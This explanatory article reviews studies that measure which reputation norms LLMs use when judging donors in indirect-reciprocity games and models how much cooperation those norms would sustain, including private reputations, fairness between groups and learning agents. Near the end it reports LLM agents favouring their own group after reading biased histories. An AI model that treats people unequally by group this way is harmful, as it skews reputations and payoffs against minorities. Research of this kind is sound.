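Each prompt named a donor and a recipient, said that the model had earlier thought the recipient good or bad, and stated whether the donor helped. The model had to label the donor "good" or "bad". Combining five wordings, nine contexts (such as a request for money to buy food), 240 ordered pairs of names, two reputations and two acts gives 5 × 9 × 240 × 2 × 2 = 43,200 prompts.

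The norm consists of four numbers, each the share of "good" verdicts for one combination of the recipient's reputation and the donor's act. For example, d(B,C) is the share when the recipient is bad (B) and the donor helps (C, for cooperation). Stern Judging is (1, 0, 0, 1) in the order d(G,C), d(G,D), d(B,C), d(B,D).

Nearly all the models approved of helping a good recipient and disapproved of refusing one. Most also approved of helping a bad recipient but varied in how often they approved of refusing one, which puts them between Scoring and Simple Standing. In most model families, the newer and larger versions were closer to Simple Standing. Only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern Judging. It approved of 83 per cent of refusals to help bad recipients and 27 per cent of acts of help towards them.

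### From verdicts to stationary states

The measured shares take the place of the zeros and ones in the norm. For bad recipients, the earlier formulas for u and v still apply, with qC = d(B,C) and qD = d(B,D). Good recipients now need the same treatment. A donor who means to help one is judged good with probability

pC = d(G,C)(ε − e2) + d(G,D)(1 − ε − e2) + e2,

and a donor who refuses one with probability

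pD = d(G,D)(1 − 2e2) + e2.

The earlier public and private equations for a population of discriminators then hold with pC in place of ε and pD in place of e2.

Pires and colleagues set both error rates to 0.01. For Llama 3.3 70B this gives pC = 0.980, pD = 0.032, u = 0.275 and v = 0.819, so g* is 0.977 with public reputations and 0.534 with private ones. The table gives the same calculation for five other models.

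| Model | d(G,C) | d(G,D) | d(B,C) | d(B,D) | Public g* | Private g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.022 | 0.265 | 0.826 | 0.977 | 0.534 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.197 | 0.997 | 0.685 | 0.974 | 0.930 |
| Grok 2 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.723 | 0.506 | 0.962 | 0.623 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.000 | 0.004 | 0.956 | 0.135 | 0.878 | 0.635 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.961 | 0.000 | 0.461 | 0.007 | 0.226 | 0.031 |
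| Llama 2 7B | 1.000 | 0.849 | 1.000 | 0.835 | 0.986 | 0.987 |

Llama 2 7B has the highest good fraction, but its norm supports no cooperation once people can change their strategies. Helping a good recipient raises the chance of being judged good by only 0.147, because the model also labels most refusals to help as good. At b/c = 5, that increase is worth 0.73c, which is less than the cost of helping, c.

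### Strategy change in a population of 100

To predict cooperation, Pires and colleagues modeled a population of 100 people who can switch between helping everyone, refusing everyone and discriminating. They solved the reputation equations for each of the 5,151 possible mixes of these strategies and calculated the payoff to each strategy. One person at a time may change strategy, either at random, with probability 0.01, or by comparing payoffs with someone else. If the other person earns Δ more, the chance of copying them is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)).

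These rules define a Markov chain, whose long-run distribution gives the share of time the population spends in each mix. The cooperation index is the average cooperation rate over that distribution. Unlike the invasion test, the index allows for chance and repeated mutation, and it doesn't depend on the starting mix. The values below are for public reputations and b/c = 5.

| Norm | Cooperation if everyone discriminates | Cooperation index near this norm |
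|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | 0.971 | 0.96 |
| Simple Standing | 0.971 | 0.75 |
| Scoring | 0.332 | 0.51 |
| Shunning | 0.332 | 0.24 |

Stern Judging and Simple Standing have the same stationary state among discriminators, so the gap between 0.96 and 0.75 must come from changes in strategy. As in the invasion test, a lone helper loses less under Simple Standing (0.019 with c = 1) than under Stern Judging (0.114). A discriminator who compares payoffs with her therefore copies her with probability 0.495 under Simple Standing and 0.472 under Stern Judging. Because 0.495 is so close to one half, helpers can easily drift into the population under Simple Standing. Once discriminators fall below about 21 per cent, refusers earn more than discriminators and can spread.

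Under Scoring, the index is higher than the cooperation rate among discriminators, because helpers can invade and their unconditional help raises cooperation.

### Why the best public norm fails in private

Of the 21 measured norms, Llama 3.3 70B's produced the most cooperation when reputations were public, but its index was close to zero when they were private. With public reputations, helping a good recipient raises a discriminator's chance of a good verdict by 0.949, and discriminators earn more than refusers once they exceed 21 per cent of the population. A lone helper earns 0.086 less than discriminators, more than four times the gap under Simple Standing.

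When opinions are private, Stern Judging collapses because donor and observer often disagree about the recipient. Among discriminators, helping then raises the chance of being judged good by only 0.253 on average. In a population of discriminators and refusers, discriminators earn more only if they make up at least 87 per cent of the population. A population that has drifted into refusing is therefore very unlikely to recover.

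Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm is close to Scoring, so its verdicts depend little on what the observer thinks of the recipient. Helping still raises the chance of a good verdict by 0.90 when opinions are private. Cooperation under this norm was moderate in both settings.

The good fraction alone would have ranked some models wrongly. With public reputations it is higher for GPT-4o than for Grok 2, but of the two, only Grok 2's norm produced high cooperation. Pires and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's result to its approval of some refusals towards good recipients, which makes refusing less harmful to a donor's reputation.

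They also tried to steer four of the models with instructions. When told that the goal was to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards Scoring, which is a poor choice if reputations are public. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of refusing to help bad recipients fell from 0.70 to 0.44, and its approval of helping them rose from 0.62 to 0.87. At b/c = 5, discriminators resist invasion by helpers under its original norm but not under the new one. Models were also told to imagine that everyone judged as they did. Under this instruction, Llama 3.1 8B's approval of helping good recipients fell from 0.85 to 0.02.

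### Newer models and larger groups

Developers have since replaced all the models in this study with newer ones, so the table is a better guide to the method than to current AI. Between September and December 2025, Wei and colleagues asked two later models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge players in their three-player public goods game. The prompts called the two actions X and Y to avoid the moral overtones of "cooperate" and "defect", and each model judged every situation 50 times.

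When the prompt gave only the rules and reputations, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every situation, which is close to Scoring. Wei and colleagues then added background knowledge in two versions of the prompt. One described what the leading eight have in common, and the other stated that the norm should sustain cooperation and deter free riding. Both versions made the models more likely to approve of withholding, mostly when both co-players were bad.

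When exactly one co-player was bad, the models only occasionally allowed a good player to withhold help, so their verdicts do not follow the part of the "all good, help; one bad, halt" rule that keeps free riders out. Wei and colleagues compared the verdicts with this rule but did not calculate a cooperation rate from them. Such a calculation would have to account for the fact that group games can have two stable reputation levels.

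### When verdicts depend on group membership

A model's average norm can conceal unequal treatment. Pires and colleagues found that changing the gender or region suggested by the names shifted average approval by up to almost 10 per cent. On average, the models were more lenient towards a woman who refused a man than towards a man who refused a woman. If such differences affect real reputations, the fraction of people with good reputations will differ between groups.

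Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, provide equations for this case. A majority makes up a share p of the population and a minority the rest. Everyone mixes at random and reputations are public, but both the norm and the strategies may treat insiders and outsiders differently. Let JM(in,G) be the chance that a majority donor is judged good after meeting a good recipient from their own group, and define the other chances in the same way. With gM and gm for the two good fractions, the equations are

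dgM/dt = p[JM(in,G)gM + JM(in,B)(1 − gM)] + (1 − p)[JM(out,G)gm + JM(out,B)(1 − gm)] − gM

dgm/dt = p[Jm(out,G)gM + Jm(out,B)(1 − gM)] + (1 − p)[Jm(in,G)gm + Jm(in,B)(1 − gm)] − gm.

Smit and Santos multiply the first right-hand side by p and the second by 1 − p, which changes the speed of convergence but not the stationary state. Their printed constant term for the majority also swaps the in-group and out-group chances. Both equations are linear, and with assessment errors, differences such as JM(in,G) − JM(in,B) lie strictly between −1 and 1. If two populations start from different reputations, the larger of the two gaps between them therefore always shrinks, so there is only one stationary state and every population converges to it.

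Suppose that the majority is 90 per cent of the population, both error rates are 0.01 and everyone discriminates by reputation alone. Observers judge encounters within a group by Simple Standing and encounters between groups by Shunning. The equations become

1.00882 gM = 0.892 + 0.09702 gm

1.00098 gm = 0.108 + 0.87318 gM,

which give gM = 0.977 and gm = 0.960. Minority members look worse because most of their encounters are with outsiders, where the stricter norm applies. Smit and Santos measure fairness as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group. At b/c = 5 it is 0.98 here.

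They searched 65,536 combinations of 256 norms and 16 strategies for each group, looking for those that no rival strategy can invade. If the majority refuses to cooperate with anyone, the minority can't sustain cooperation even among its own members, but the majority can still sustain cooperation among its members when the minority refuses everyone. Norms that ignore group membership always led to fair outcomes, but not always to cooperative ones. The combinations that did best on both fairness and cooperation used Simple Standing or Stern Judging for encounters within groups, and either one for encounters between groups.

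### Testing the prediction with learning agents

A stable combination is useful only if a population can reach it. To test whether one can, Smit and Santos simulated 50 agents, 45 of them in the majority. The agents learned by trial and error using Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action in each situation. Each setting had 50 runs of 250,000 encounters.

Even at b/c = 10, the agents often failed to learn to cooperate under some norms for which the equations had predicted cooperation. Stern Judging and its close variants came closest to the prediction. When Stern Judging applied within groups and Simple Standing between them, the runs ended in three different patterns of behaviour about equally often. At lower b/c, success under Stern Judging depended on how many agents started with the cooperative strategy. Smit and Santos suggest that timing may explain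 part of the mismatch, because their agents update strategies and reputations after every encounter, whereas the equations assume that reputations settle before strategies change.

Stern Judging doesn't succeed in every learning setup. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where agents judge their neighbours, cooperation under Stern Judging was zero at all four levels of the temptation to defect. From the lowest level to the highest, cooperation fell from 0.80 to 0.11 under Scoring and from 0.52 to 0.37 under Simple Standing.

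### What must hold for a measured norm to predict cooperation

The four probabilities must match the verdicts a model would give in use. Pires and colleagues checked how much they vary with wording, names and context, and recalculated cooperation for norms one standard deviation from the average. Context mattered most. When the prompt described a concrete need and spelled out the costs and benefits, models were almost 40 per cent less likely to approve of refusing a bad recipient than when the prompt was vague. Missing answers are also a problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to judge, especially when the donor had refused to help, and the averages leave those cases out.

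The prediction also requires people to adopt the model's verdicts. Pires and colleagues assume that everyone consults the same model and accepts its opinion, which they name as a limitation. Partial adoption can change the result. If half of observers follow Llama 3.3 70B and half judge by Scoring, the public good fraction among discriminators falls only from 0.977 to 0.955, but helpers can now invade at b/c = 5.

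Some studies examine how people respond to AI judgement, though none measures adoption directly. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and other choices and showed no overall preference between those written by humans and those written by language models. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports experiments in which people became less trusting and cooperative when they knew that an AI was deciding for their partner, but behaved normally when they were unsure.

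The predictions for private reputations depend on how closely observers' opinions are related. Pires and colleagues describe a population in which everyone else observes each act, but their equations for private reputations treat opinions as independent, as if each act had a single observer. Simple Standing does much better when everyone watches the same act, so the equations may underestimate cooperation under norms close to it. Opinions would be even more alike if observers consulted the same model. The models ran at a setting that minimises randomness, so Llama's 83 per cent mostly reflects differences between prompts. Two observers who describe a case in the same words should therefore usually get the same verdict.

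If the population consists of AI agents, they must also act on reputations. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, propose measuring this directly as the rate of cooperation with strangers who have a high reputation score minus the rate with those who have a low one. A discriminator without errors would score 1, while helpers and refusers would score 0.

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents based on eight language models play the donation game with no fixed end. Without gossip, agents based on six of the models never helped. When recipients could gossip by commenting publicly on donors, cooperation ranged from 60 to 100 per cent. Replacing the comments with a binary signal reduced cooperation sharply when the agents weren't told which value was positive. Even when they were told, agents based on several of the models cooperated less than they had with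 comments. The equations track only a good-or-bad label, so they may leave out information that these agents use.

Finally, the prediction requires the norm to stay fixed while behaviour changes. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, by having agents in arbitrary groups divide points. Favouritism based on a group label alone mostly shrank when agents had to give something up to award points, which is a reason for caution about verdicts that require no sacrifice from a model. What the agents had seen others do mattered more. GPT-6 Astra split points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions in live games, but after reading a scripted history in which each group favoured its own members, it gave its own group 5.6 points more out of 10. Chen measured how agents share points rather than how they judge donors, but if verdicts shift in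 the same way, the four probabilities would have to be measured again as cooperation rises or falls.
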